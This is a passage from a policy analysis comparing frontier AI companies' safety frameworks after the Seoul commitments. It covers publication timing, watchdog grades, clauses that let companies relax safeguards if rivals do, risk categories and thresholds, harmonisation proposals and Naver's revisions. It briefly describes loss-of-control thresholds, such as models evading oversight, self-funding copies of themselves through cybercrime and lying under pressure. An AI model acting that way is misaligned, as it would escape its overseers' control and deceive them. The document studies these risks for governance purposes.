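The total has not changed since. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, listed these twelve companies in November 2025, METR listed the same twelve that December, and Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, counted eight signatories that had not published a framework as promised, including all three Chinese ones. Zhu was tracing revisions rather than looking for new frameworks, and may have missed one that any of the eight published quietly in 2026.

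METR's public index shows six companies without a framework rather than eight because it counts IBM and Samsung as having one. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. Neither company is in METR's list of twelve.

### Headquarters or membership?

Nine of the eleven US signatories published, compared with three of the nine based elsewhere (Naver, G42 and Cohere). Counting Cohere is generous, since METR notes that its document emphasises domain-specific risks rather than only catastrophic ones. If the location of a company's headquarters made no difference, nine or more of the twelve publishers would be US companies about one time in 25.

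That comparison overstates the pledge's effect in the United States, because four of the nine US publishers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Magic) already had a framework when they signed. Without them, five of seven US signatories published one, compared with three of nine elsewhere. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the US about one time in six, so the difference is only weak evidence.

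Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, predicts publication better than nationality does. All six signatories that belonged to the Forum in late 2024 published a framework. Among the fourteen others, three of the five US companies published one, as did three of the nine based elsewhere. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the last three members without a framework, all published within a week of one another. This is roughly the pattern peer pressure would produce in a small group whose members meet regularly and had told the public that all of them had signed. But the Forum's members were also among the largest and richest developers, with the most staff to write a framework and the most reason to think the pledge covered their models, so the record can't show whether they published because of peer pressure or for these other reasons.

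### Seven frameworks in fifteen days

Of the sixteen companies that had no framework when they signed, eight later published one. Naver did so after 27 days, but no other signatory published a first framework for more than seven months after that. Then six companies published theirs in the nine days from 3 to 11 February, about 3% of the time between the pledge and the summit. If companies had published whenever their own testing or drafting was ready, they would be unlikely to have clustered so closely.

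Amazon gave the pledge as a reason for publishing in the opening paragraph of its framework, which it called "consistent with" its endorsement of the Seoul Commitments. Google DeepMind already had a framework and didn't need a new one to meet the deadline, but it released version 2.0 on 4 February.

The February frameworks published closer to the deadline also generally contained less. In December, METR compared the frameworks on nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting deployment. In order of publication, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine, Amazon has eight, xAI six, Cohere four and NVIDIA five. The xAI count is for a revision from August 2025, and the counts don't measure the quality of each element. Naver's framework also has only five, although it wasn't rushed. Still, the pattern is consistent with companies wanting to publish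 something in time. It is also consistent with the companies that had done the least work on severe risks finishing last.

METR's comparison gives a stricter measure of what the pledge achieved, too. Only eight of the twenty signatories have a framework that covers the core of the pledge, with both capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. (The pledge allows other kinds of threshold, so the true figure for compliance might be a little higher.)

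### The Midas Project's grades

Public grading began almost at once. On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, announced a Seoul Commitment Tracker that graded the original sixteen signatories on their follow-through. The best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. Six companies received an F, and ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. The Midas Project considered the thresholds vague and incomplete even in the better frameworks, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, but it praised several companies for addressing biological weapons, cybersecurity, model autonomy and deceptive alignment (in which a model behaves well only to hide other aims).

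On METR's list, however, ten of the same sixteen companies had published a framework by that date. METR's total of twelve also includes Magic and NVIDIA, which the Midas Project did not grade. Both figures can be right, because METR counts any company that has a framework, while the Midas Project asked whether a company had delivered everything in the pledge. The six companies with no framework on severe risks would fail that test automatically and were probably the six with an F. That leaves four companies that had published a framework but still fell short. The press release names two of them, Meta and xAI. Meta published a week before the deadline, so its failure must have concerned the content.

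These grades depend on how specific the grader thinks a promise has to be, and a more lenient grader could have passed Meta. METR's count is the better measure of whether the deadline produced documents, while the Midas Project's comes closer to measuring whether the companies kept their word.

### How much the audience mattered after February

Criticism did not persuade the remaining eight companies to publish. Mistral AI, which the Midas Project singled out, had published nothing by September 2026, and neither had the other seven, after more than eighteen months.

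xAI issued a new draft on 20 February, the day after the grades came out, but that was probably a coincidence, since the only existing commitment that Zhu found materially changed had become weaker. The word "draft" stayed on the document until August.

Public grading continued, but it had little visible effect on the worst performers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Mistral and xAI failing grades overall in July 2026. Anthropic ranked first with a C+. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

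Governments put little pressure on companies that missed the deadline. Ten of the original sixteen had not yet published when the UK government added the four late signatories, and its technology ministry did not reply when MLex asked for comment. The Paris summit was also a poor occasion for holding companies to account. The first meeting in the series had been called the AI Safety Summit and this one was the AI Action Summit, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted the change in rhetoric at Paris. That change came too late to affect frameworks that were already finished, but it may help explain why no company felt obliged to publish one in March or April.

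Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that AI companies also kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Outsiders can check for a watermark much more easily than they can check a server's security. The eight missing frameworks are more striking because publication was the one promise that outsiders could easily see broken, yet the pressure failed for half the companies it might have moved.

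Zhu's results suggest that the companies which did publish care how their frameworks look. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and found that three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. For 70% of the weakened or removed commitments, a reader of the company's own account of the revision would not learn which commitment had changed and in which direction, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Companies left out 33% of the weakened or removed commitments entirely and 30% of the strengthened ones, so they seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but describe the strengthened commitments more clearly. An AI system did the first round of coding and no human coded independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

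### Was the work already under way?

The bunching does not prove that the pledge caused much, because the companies may have been writing frameworks anyway and the summit may only have fixed the release date. At the time of the pledge, Amazon said that the commitments "in many ways represent the culmination of a multi-year effort" (AWSInsider, 2024). Naver's 27 days would have been very quick for a company starting from nothing. NVIDIA published ten days after its name appeared on the list, so it had probably begun before it signed, and Magic had published seven months before it signed. Signing does not seem to have prompted the work at either NVIDIA or Magic.

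Later events give some support to the idea that the deadline only brought forward frameworks that would have appeared during 2025. If so, no new frameworks should have appeared in the months after it, and none did. But the same would be true if the pressure had lapsed after the summit, so the length of the gap doesn't settle the matter.

The companies with the thinnest documents are a better test of whether the deadline mattered. xAI released a draft on the opening day, and Cohere's framework had four of METR's nine elements. Neither document looks like the product of long preparation, and both companies might well have published nothing on severe risks in 2025 without a deadline. The sceptic's account is more plausible for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, given the Forum's guidance on frameworks the previous November, although Amazon thanked METR for feedback "during the development of this Framework"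 and still seems to have been editing the file on the last day. A deadline can matter even to a team already at work, because large companies have many drafts that they never publish, and a promise closely associated with the chief executive helps get a draft through legal review.

The deadline probably explains why most of the February frameworks appeared when they did, and why perhaps two or three companies published one at all. It can't explain the three oldest frameworks, which together already contained most of the categories that spread.

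### When rivals set the standard

Watching their peers can also lead companies to lower their standards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a coordination problem among leading developers, in which each company's safety measures work less well if others don't adopt comparable ones. Suppose two developers have equally capable models that could help a novice make a pathogen. The first adds strict filters, which cost money and annoy some legitimate biologists, but the second doesn't. Anyone who wants to make a pathogen uses the second model, so the first company has paid for its filters and the world is hardly safer. The first company will be tempted to write into its framework that it may relax its filters if a rival has none.

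Several of the leading developers have written something of the kind:

- Google DeepMind's version of February 2025 warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Version 3.0, that September, added that the extra risk from a model relative to competitors' models could inform decisions about deployment.
- OpenAI's version 2, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities, the two levels in its framework, without comparable protection.
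- Anthropic had promised in version 2.2 to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its security. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it promised to delay development as needed if it is in the lead and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Meta reached a similar result through definitions. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and the Center for AI Policy complained that "uniquely" was unclear. If a rival's model already enables the same attack, Meta's arguably does not uniquely enable it. In late March 2025, Meta also replaced the file on its website without changing the version number. Zhu found that Meta had removed the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework now applied only to models that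 exceed the existing frontier, which is narrower than the pledge.

Even the measurement of uplift can depend on what competitors release. Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons covers help beyond "other publicly available research or tools". A rival's public chatbot is arguably such a tool. If so, each careless release by a rival makes Amazon's next model look less dangerous. OpenAI avoided this for its High threshold in biology and chemistry by fixing the baseline at the tools available in 2021.

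There are reasonable arguments for these clauses. A safeguard that prevents no harm serves no purpose, and a company that falls behind because of it loses whatever influence it had over the field. Anthropic argued that its revision aimed at unilateral commitments that are "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". A company that states its exception openly is also easier to hold to account than one that makes an unconditional promise it expects to break.

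The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model contains no exception for what rivals do. Once several companies make their safeguards conditional in this way, the least careful developer with a capable model can influence the standards of all of them. That developer need not be a signatory, since OpenAI's clause refers to any other developer. Each company also judges its rivals' safeguards itself, and would profit from rating them low.

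These clauses lower a safeguard only if a company invokes them, but they change the effect of peer pressure. In February 2025, the example of other companies gave a company a reason to publish, but under a conditional framework it can also be a reason for a company to relax its safeguards. The reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and that such changes had undermined frameworks across the industry. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a remedy in which the companies' differing thresholds are translated into common numerical minimums that an auditor could check. The proposal covers cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI R&D.

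## How alike are the risk categories in the published frameworks?

By December 2025, eleven of the twelve published frameworks covered chemical or biological weapons, ten covered cyberattacks and six covered automated AI R&D, according to a table in METR's comparison. The companies name many of the same risks but agree much less on thresholds. Two companies can both list biological weapons, for example, and still differ on who a model would have to help, how much, and compared with what.

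### Counting the categories

The table below sorts METR's entries into five groups. "Threshold" means the company describes a level of capability or a test score for that danger. "Named" means the company lists the danger but gives neither.

| Framework | Chemical or biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI R&D | Other autonomy or loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Threshold | Named | Threshold | No | No |
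| OpenAI | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold (exploratory) | Threshold (exploratory) |
| Magic | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | No |
| Naver | Named | No | No | Named | No |
| Meta | Threshold | Threshold | No | No | No |
| G42 | Threshold | Threshold | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No | Malware only | No | No | No |
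| Microsoft | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | No |
| Amazon | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | No | No |
| xAI | Threshold | Named | No | Threshold | No |
| NVIDIA | Named | Named | No | No | Named |
| Total | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Some entries were close calls. Cohere gives malware as an example of malicious use, and counting it would raise the total for cyberattacks from ten to eleven. But Cohere's framework concerns risks to its business customers, which are quite different from an attack on a power grid, so ten seems the better figure. Naver mentions biochemical weapons only as an example of misuse, but this still counts because it is the same danger the other companies describe.

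The number of frameworks that cover loss of control depends on the definition. Five cover some form of autonomy, misalignment or loss of control apart from automated AI R&D. The total rises to eight if automated AI R&D counts as a form of autonomy, as it does in Microsoft's framework. Only Google DeepMind, Magic and Microsoft cover both automated AI R&D and one of the other forms. Summaries more often use the higher figure, but it combines two different risks, since a model could do most of a laboratory's research and still obey its operators, or resist shutdown without being good at research.

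Counting only companies that set a threshold lowers the totals to nine for chemical or biological weapons and seven for cyberattacks. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but did not decide what level would require stronger safeguards. xAI relied on its model refusing to help with cyberattacks and said it was still working on something more enforceable. The total for automated AI R&D stays at six, because every company that lists it also sets a threshold. Perhaps companies list weapons because readers expect them to, but list automated research only if they have thought about it.

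The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) compares the same twelve frameworks and differs from METR on only one company, G42, which it lists as covering autonomous operation and advanced manipulation. G42 describes both on its website as "potential future additions", so METR's narrower reading is closer to what the company had adopted. The broader reading would add one framework to each of the last two columns.

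Several companies have revised their lists since the table was compiled. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control, Anthropic has dropped its entry for cyber operations, and Naver has issued a new framework. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, keeps the same five categories.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon track the same three dangers, and Magic and Microsoft track those three plus a form of autonomy. G42 lists only biological weapons and cyberattacks, and Meta lists those plus chemical weapons. Meta's list matches what the Frontier Model Forum recommended to its members in November 2024, so the Forum's guidance may have influenced it. G42's list is harder to trace to an adviser. METR helped the company with its framework, but G42 set thresholds for only two of the four capabilities that METR had presented as common ground.

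Automated AI R&D should be better evidence of whether companies borrowed their categories, because a company far behind the frontier had little reason to think of it alone. Apart from the companies with the three oldest frameworks, only Magic, Microsoft and Amazon set a threshold for it. Magic had an obvious reason to, since it was itself trying to automate coding and research. Microsoft's top level applies to a model that could take over all of the company's AI research "at a fraction of human labor costs". Google DeepMind had used the same test, in nearly the same words, in May 2024, and METR had reprinted it that August. Microsoft's staff are unlikely to have arrived at this phrase independently.

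### Twelve frameworks or twenty signatories

All of these totals leave out the eight signatories that published no framework on severe risks. Including them changes the result considerably.

| Category | Share of 12 frameworks | Share of 20 signatories | Share of the 17 signatories other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 92% | 55% | 47% |
| Cyberattack | 83% | 50% | 41% |
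| Automated AI R&D, autonomy or loss of control | 67% | 40% | 29% |
| Automated AI R&D alone | 50% | 30% | 18% |
| Manipulation | 17% | 10% | 6% |

The first column shows only what companies include when they write a framework, and nearly all of them include chemical or biological weapons. But the companies that wrote frameworks were probably already more concerned about catastrophic risk than the others, or better staffed to deal with it, so a high share among them is weak evidence of how widely the pledge spread the categories.

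Counting all twenty signatories gives a better measure of how far the categories have spread, since all of them promised a framework. Counted this way, the share covering biological weapons falls from nearly all to a small majority, and the share covering automated AI R&D falls from half to less than a third. Some signatories may use categories they haven't published. Mistral AI, for example, may test its models for biological risks without publishing its thresholds. But outsiders can't use a private list to compare companies, and the signatories promised to publish.

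The last column comes closest to measuring spread because it excludes the three companies whose frameworks predate Seoul and could have been copied by the others. Fewer than half of the remaining signatories have published a framework that covers even the most common category, and fewer than one in five have published one that covers automated AI R&D. The three that cover automated AI R&D are all headquartered in the United States.

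### Who would the model have to help?

The strongest evidence that the frameworks have converged is in their thresholds for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the thresholds of the Forum's six members at the time and finds that they differ only slightly. A model reaches the threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift" and describes an emerging consensus on it. G42, which was not a member, has a similar threshold.

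The frameworks agree less when their thresholds are compared part by part. The table uses the versions in METR's comparison, but takes Anthropic's baseline from the Forum's brief.

| Company | Who receives help | What they could then do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | Online resources of 2023 |
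| OpenAI (High) | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A baseline without generative AI |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Other available means, since the model must "uniquely enable" the scenario |
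| Microsoft (High) | Someone with a science education, or an expert with a doctorate | Develop and deliver a known CBRN weapon, or a novel one in the expert's case | No stated baseline |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon | No stated baseline |

OpenAI calls someone with a basic technical education a "novice", while Microsoft calls the same person a "medium-skilled actor". Microsoft applies its top risk level, Critical, to models that significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled actor or help an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat. OpenAI also has a level called Critical, but a model would not reach it by helping a beginner make a known weapon.

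Six companies could test the same model, agree on every result and still disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold. Suppose a new model gives a science graduate substantial help in making a known biological weapon, far more than any resource available in 2023, but no more than a rival's public chatbot already gives. OpenAI's High threshold applies. Anthropic's probably does too, if the graduate could also deploy the weapon. Microsoft would rate the model High rather than Critical. Meta could argue that its threshold does not apply, because the rival's chatbot enables the same thing. Google DeepMind's answer depends on an estimate of expected harm, and G42's depends on whether someone with less training than the graduate would also succeed.

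The Forum acknowledges most of these gaps. All six members describe the amount of help with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and none of these has an agreed measure. The Forum says this subjectivity may make companies harder to compare. It also leaves the choice of baseline open, since a fixed year may become unrealistic as other tools improve. Even the difference between 2021 and 2023 could matter, because the public had chatbots by 2023 and Anthropic's baseline might include them.

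The differences matter because models have improved gradually, so they can reach one company's threshold before another's. Developers have also struggled to say when a model has crossed a threshold. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as past its lower biological threshold in May 2025 as a precaution, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 later that year without definitive evidence. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its own threshold. Gemini may have been less dangerous, but the companies' thresholds and tests differ too much for an outsider to tell.

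### The same problem in other categories

The six thresholds for automated AI R&D differ even more. In the version METR compared, Anthropic's lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. OpenAI's High level requires a model to have the same effect as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind has one threshold for substantially accelerating AI progress and another for automating the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities. Amazon's threshold requires a model to replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. A model that could do a junior researcher's job would therefore have triggered stronger safeguards at Anthropic but not at Amazon.

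Meta also mentions automated AI R&D, but as a factor in estimating how much a model's other abilities could improve. That seems reasonable, since faster research is dangerous mainly for what it produces. A search for the term would therefore find seven companies, though only six treat it as a category.

Loss of control has the widest range of meanings. Google DeepMind looks for reasoning that would let a model get round basic oversight. Magic's threshold is a model that could use cybercrime to keep itself running and pay for copies of itself. Microsoft's High level for advanced autonomy is a model that can complete several days' worth of general human work, or most coding tasks, at an expert's level. A model could meet that threshold while being honest and obedient. xAI uses MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model lies under pressure, and requires a dishonesty rate below 50%. A model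 that lied in 40% of the MASK tests would therefore satisfy xAI, which is a surprisingly generous limit for a test related to loss of control.

xAI's biological threshold is different in kind, too. The company requires its model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That measures how often the model refuses, whereas the other companies' thresholds concern what it could do if it didn't refuse. A very dangerous model with good filters would pass xAI's test and still cross OpenAI's threshold, and OpenAI would then ask whether the filters were good enough.

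Meanwhile, the industry has claimed a broader consensus. In November 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's members could not agree on whether frameworks should cover autonomy. By June 2025, the Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) included advanced autonomous behaviour in the emerging consensus, alongside CBRN and cyber threats, while noting that methods for assessing it were still evolving. Meta, a Forum member, had no autonomy category in its framework at the time, so the report may have been describing agreement about what frameworks should cover.

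### Can the thresholds share a scale?

Translating the thresholds into a common unit is one way to test how similar they are. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Wilber Sean Anterola and three colleagues, does this for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company could still set a stricter threshold than the common minimum.

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the researchers start with the expected annual harm from each type of attack. This is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from a success. The extra harm due to AI is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, added up over all types of attack. The researchers then multiply this extra harm by a factor for how widely the model is available. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through an interface, 2 for a model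 whose weights anyone can download, and close to zero for one that stays inside the company.

Their figures for ransomware attacks on large businesses show how the calculation works. They assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a baseline of $100 billion. A model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, and 60% of the added attempts succeed, causing $12 billion of extra harm through 3,000 more successful attacks. Over all ten types of attack, public access to such a model adds about $68 billion of harm a year. To bring this below $1 billion, a figure borrowed from California's law on frontier AI, the developer would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of what public release allows.

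The researchers describe their inputs as illustrative, and the dollar total deserves little weight. They chose the baseline figures to add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion in global cybercrime, which has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Nearly three quarters of the extra harm comes from phishing, common malware and similar crimes, so their method still gives about $50 billion for a model that has never completed a sophisticated attack. The total changes too little between models that are weak at hacking and models that are strong at it to be much use as a threshold for advanced cyber capabilities.

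The proposed minimum is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, not on the dollar figures. It requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole attack within a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 did so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, succeeded in two of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, released the same month, succeeded in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation.

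The researchers require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero, to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the matter. But with the interval they chose, Clopper–Pearson, this happens whenever a model succeeds at least once, so one lucky run would still be enough. An auditor could easily fix this, for example by requiring a minimum success rate, but that would bring back the arbitrary number the researchers hoped to avoid.

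The cyber thresholds are partly comparable. OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold both describe help with large attacks on defended targets. OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm expected, so a model could cross one and not the other. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold at all. When GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's High level, the company's framework called for stronger safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack, but Anthropic's framework didn't require a response. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily, but thresholds are meant to limit that discretion.

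The companies' lower thresholds are worded more alike in biology than in cybersecurity, but there is too little evidence to set a common number. Researchers can estimate the frequency and cost of cyberattacks from incident reports and surveys. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no usable data for any of the three terms in the formula. Experts can estimate the terms, but nobody can check those estimates against past attacks.

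An attacker has to succeed at several stages in turn, so the overall chance of success is roughly the chances at each stage multiplied together. Suppose a plan has two stages, one that depends on knowledge, with a 50% chance of success, and one that depends on laboratory skill, with a 1% chance. A model that makes the knowledge stage certain to succeed doubles the overall chance, but only from 0.5% to 1%. Most tests measure help with knowledge, and models already score near the maximum on some of them. There is much less evidence on practical stages, where help would matter most. The researchers add that new laboratory tools are lowering the practical barriers and that some stages have several alternative routes, so a difficult stage may not keep the overall chance low for long.

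Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to measuring the whole process. People with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory protocols as those without it. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just short of the company's advance warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, and other laboratories cannot repeat them. The researchers concluded that no existing test covers the whole process, still distinguishes between the best models and has been validated across companies. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold. Similar wording in a rival's framework is therefore weak evidence that the two companies would act at the same point.

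For automated AI R&D, the researchers abandoned expected harm and compared rates of progress instead, because there are no past cases from which to estimate the harm. By then Anthropic had changed its threshold to a doubling of the rate of AI progress that was plausibly due to automation. OpenAI's Critical level includes a speed-up to five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating".

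The first two can be made equivalent by comparing the extra progress each produces. Call a normal year's progress one unit. At double speed, a year produces two units, one more than usual. At five times normal speed, three months produce 1.25 units instead of 0.25, also one more than usual. The researchers therefore propose a common minimum of five times the normal rate for at least three months. They measure progress with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, compared with 16 a year between two earlier Claude models, or 2.7 times the normal rate, well short of the proposed five.

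The three tests are less equivalent than they look. If the pace of AI progress doubled and stayed there for a decade, it would meet Anthropic's condition after a year but never meet the proposed minimum. Claude Mythos Preview already exceeded that doubled pace, though only over 134 days and without proof that automation was the cause. The comparison also omits OpenAI's lower level, for research assistants, which a model would presumably reach first. The proposed minimum is still the easiest of the three for an outsider to apply, since it needs only benchmark scores and release dates. But it works as a minimum largely because it adopts the most demanding condition for triggering safeguards, so a company could reach its own threshold long before the common one.

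### What companies do at a threshold

The frameworks also agree more on what a document should contain than on what a company must do, and they agree least on the elements most likely to delay a product or reveal that it is dangerous. METR found safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a plan for future updates in all twelve. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine include capability thresholds, nine describe conditions for halting deployment and eight describe conditions for halting development. Seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests, without which a low score might only reflect weak testing.

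The companies respond differently to the highest level of risk. Meta stops development if it cannot reduce a critical risk. OpenAI halts development at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Amazon promises only not to deploy the model. At NVIDIA, a model with the highest risk score can go ahead after a detailed assessment if an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee, approves it.

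Security requirements differ even where the thresholds are close. For its CBRN threshold, Google DeepMind recommends security that would stop most professional but opportunistic attempts to steal the model. For a similar threshold, Anthropic's standard requires protection against organised cybercrime groups and its own employees, and Microsoft's requires protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders. Both are closer to the next level up on the scale Google DeepMind uses. If each company had an equally capable model that crossed its threshold, Google DeepMind's would probably have the weakest required protection, though the company could choose to do more.

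Bengio and colleagues found similar variation in how often companies test their models, how much margin they leave between a warning and a threshold, and whether they would delete a model's weights or only pause work on it. They also note that the frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike practice in aviation or nuclear power. Without such a limit, outsiders can't tell how much risk a company has accepted, even if it follows its framework.

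The frameworks are most alike where companies had a text to work from. The Seoul pledge provided an outline for the documents, and earlier lists provided the names of the dangers. Neither provided a common trigger point, standard test or required response, and companies still differ on all three. The shared labels are good evidence that companies drew on one another's work or on the same sources, but not that they would stop at the same level of danger.

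## What did developers in Korea, the Gulf, Europe and Canada adopt?

The American frameworks mostly share names for the main dangers, even where their thresholds differ. Those names spread less in other countries. The six signatories based in South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and Canada are Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Mistral AI and Cohere. They had the same deadline as Amazon and Microsoft and could read much the same guidance, but their documents, where they exist, have little in common.

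### Naver's first framework

Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X family of language models. Its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)*, dated 17 June 2024, covers two risks, "loss of control" and "misuse". It defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", which Naver says goes far beyond the effects of present-day automation. It defines misuse as using AI systems to develop hazardous biochemical weapons, or otherwise using them against their original purpose.

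Naver's definition of loss of control is more drastic than any other in METR's comparison. Its wording seems closer to a question in the research group AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers than to anything in the three earlier company frameworks. That question is about extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment of the human species. If Naver took the phrase from the surveys, it was drawing on public debate about AI risk as well as on other developers.

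Naver addressed loss of control by scheduling assessments of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable systems that exist now or will exist in the next few years. It would assess these systems every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. It suggested training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) as an indicator of performance. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar rule, with tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Naver probably borrowed the idea from Anthropic, though it did not explain why it chose six.

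Naver's framework sets a schedule for when to look for danger but doesn't specify what result would count as dangerous. That is presumably why METR didn't count Naver among the nine companies with capability thresholds.

For misuse, Naver classified systems by whether their purpose was general or special and whether their need for safeguards was low or high. It would release a general-purpose system with a low need and monitor it afterwards, but hold back one with a high need until the safeguards worked. It would give special-purpose systems with a low need only to authorised users, and would not release those with a high need. Naver's example of a special purpose was "biochemical weaponization". In its press release, it gave a more plausible example, a system that only qualified people could use to develop biochemical materials.

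Naver listed loss of control and biochemical weapons as risks but described no test for either. In April 2024 it had invited people to attack language models in seven areas: human rights violations, disinformation, inconsistency, cyberattacks, bias, illegal content and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards). Cyberattacks were not among the risks it listed. The datasets it applied to HyperCLOVA X came from its research on Korean culture and society, including social bias. A company that had copied its risk categories would leave this kind of gap, but so might one that named a danger it took seriously before it knew how to measure it, as Anthropic did with cyberattacks in 2023.

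Naver also wanted to adapt safety work to different countries. It planned to develop "sovereign AI" (models built around a country's own language and culture) with partners abroad, and to identify the risks particular to each culture. This part of the framework was more closely related to Naver's business than the two main risks were.

(The PDF now on Naver's website names as its manager an AI Safety Center that the company set up only in March 2026, so Naver has edited the file since 2024. The press release from 17 June 2024 describes the same two risks, the three-month assessments and the sixfold trigger.)

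### What Naver changed in 2026

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (7 July 2026) calls the first version a "Beta" and replaces its two risks with a grid. The grid combines three groups Naver wants to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") with three values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). The nine combinations are Naver's full list of risks. The framework gives no examples of any of them, so the people reviewing each service have to decide what each one covers.

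| | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Naver assesses | AI systems, mainly by capability and purpose | Services, including those that combine several models |
| Dangers named | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | Nine combinations of a group and a value |
| Timing | Every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance | Across the life of a service, with an impact assessment before launch for the riskiest |
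| Strictest response in the matrix | Do not deploy | Assess before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |
| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | Board, through its risk management committee |

Naver wrote that the grid builds on the misuse risks in the first version, but did not mention loss of control or explain why it removed that risk. It also removed biochemical weapons. A reviewer could still classify a biological attack under the life and safety of members of society, but nothing in the document would prompt them to. Naver expects new risks from agents (AI systems that act for a user) and promises to examine any that need defining, so some form of loss of control could return.

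The new matrix first separates general services from those in special domains, where Naver uses what Korea's AI Basic Act calls high-impact AI. It then sorts services by likely impact and, for general services, by whether the scope is broad or narrow. Two cells in the old matrix required Naver to hold a system back, but none in the new one do. For example, if a search assistant could help a biology student make a pathogen, the 2024 rules would have required Naver to withhold it until the safeguards worked. The 2026 rules would class it as a general service with a broad scope and require the team to set suitable safeguards in advance. The resulting filters might be the same, and Naver would still check whether the assistant met its safety standards and could delay it if not.

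Naver gave three reasons for the new approach:

- It is adding AI to search, shopping and other services, and the same model may need different safeguards in each.
- Its services increasingly combine several models, some from outside suppliers, whereas in 2024 a service typically relied on one large model.
- The AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026.

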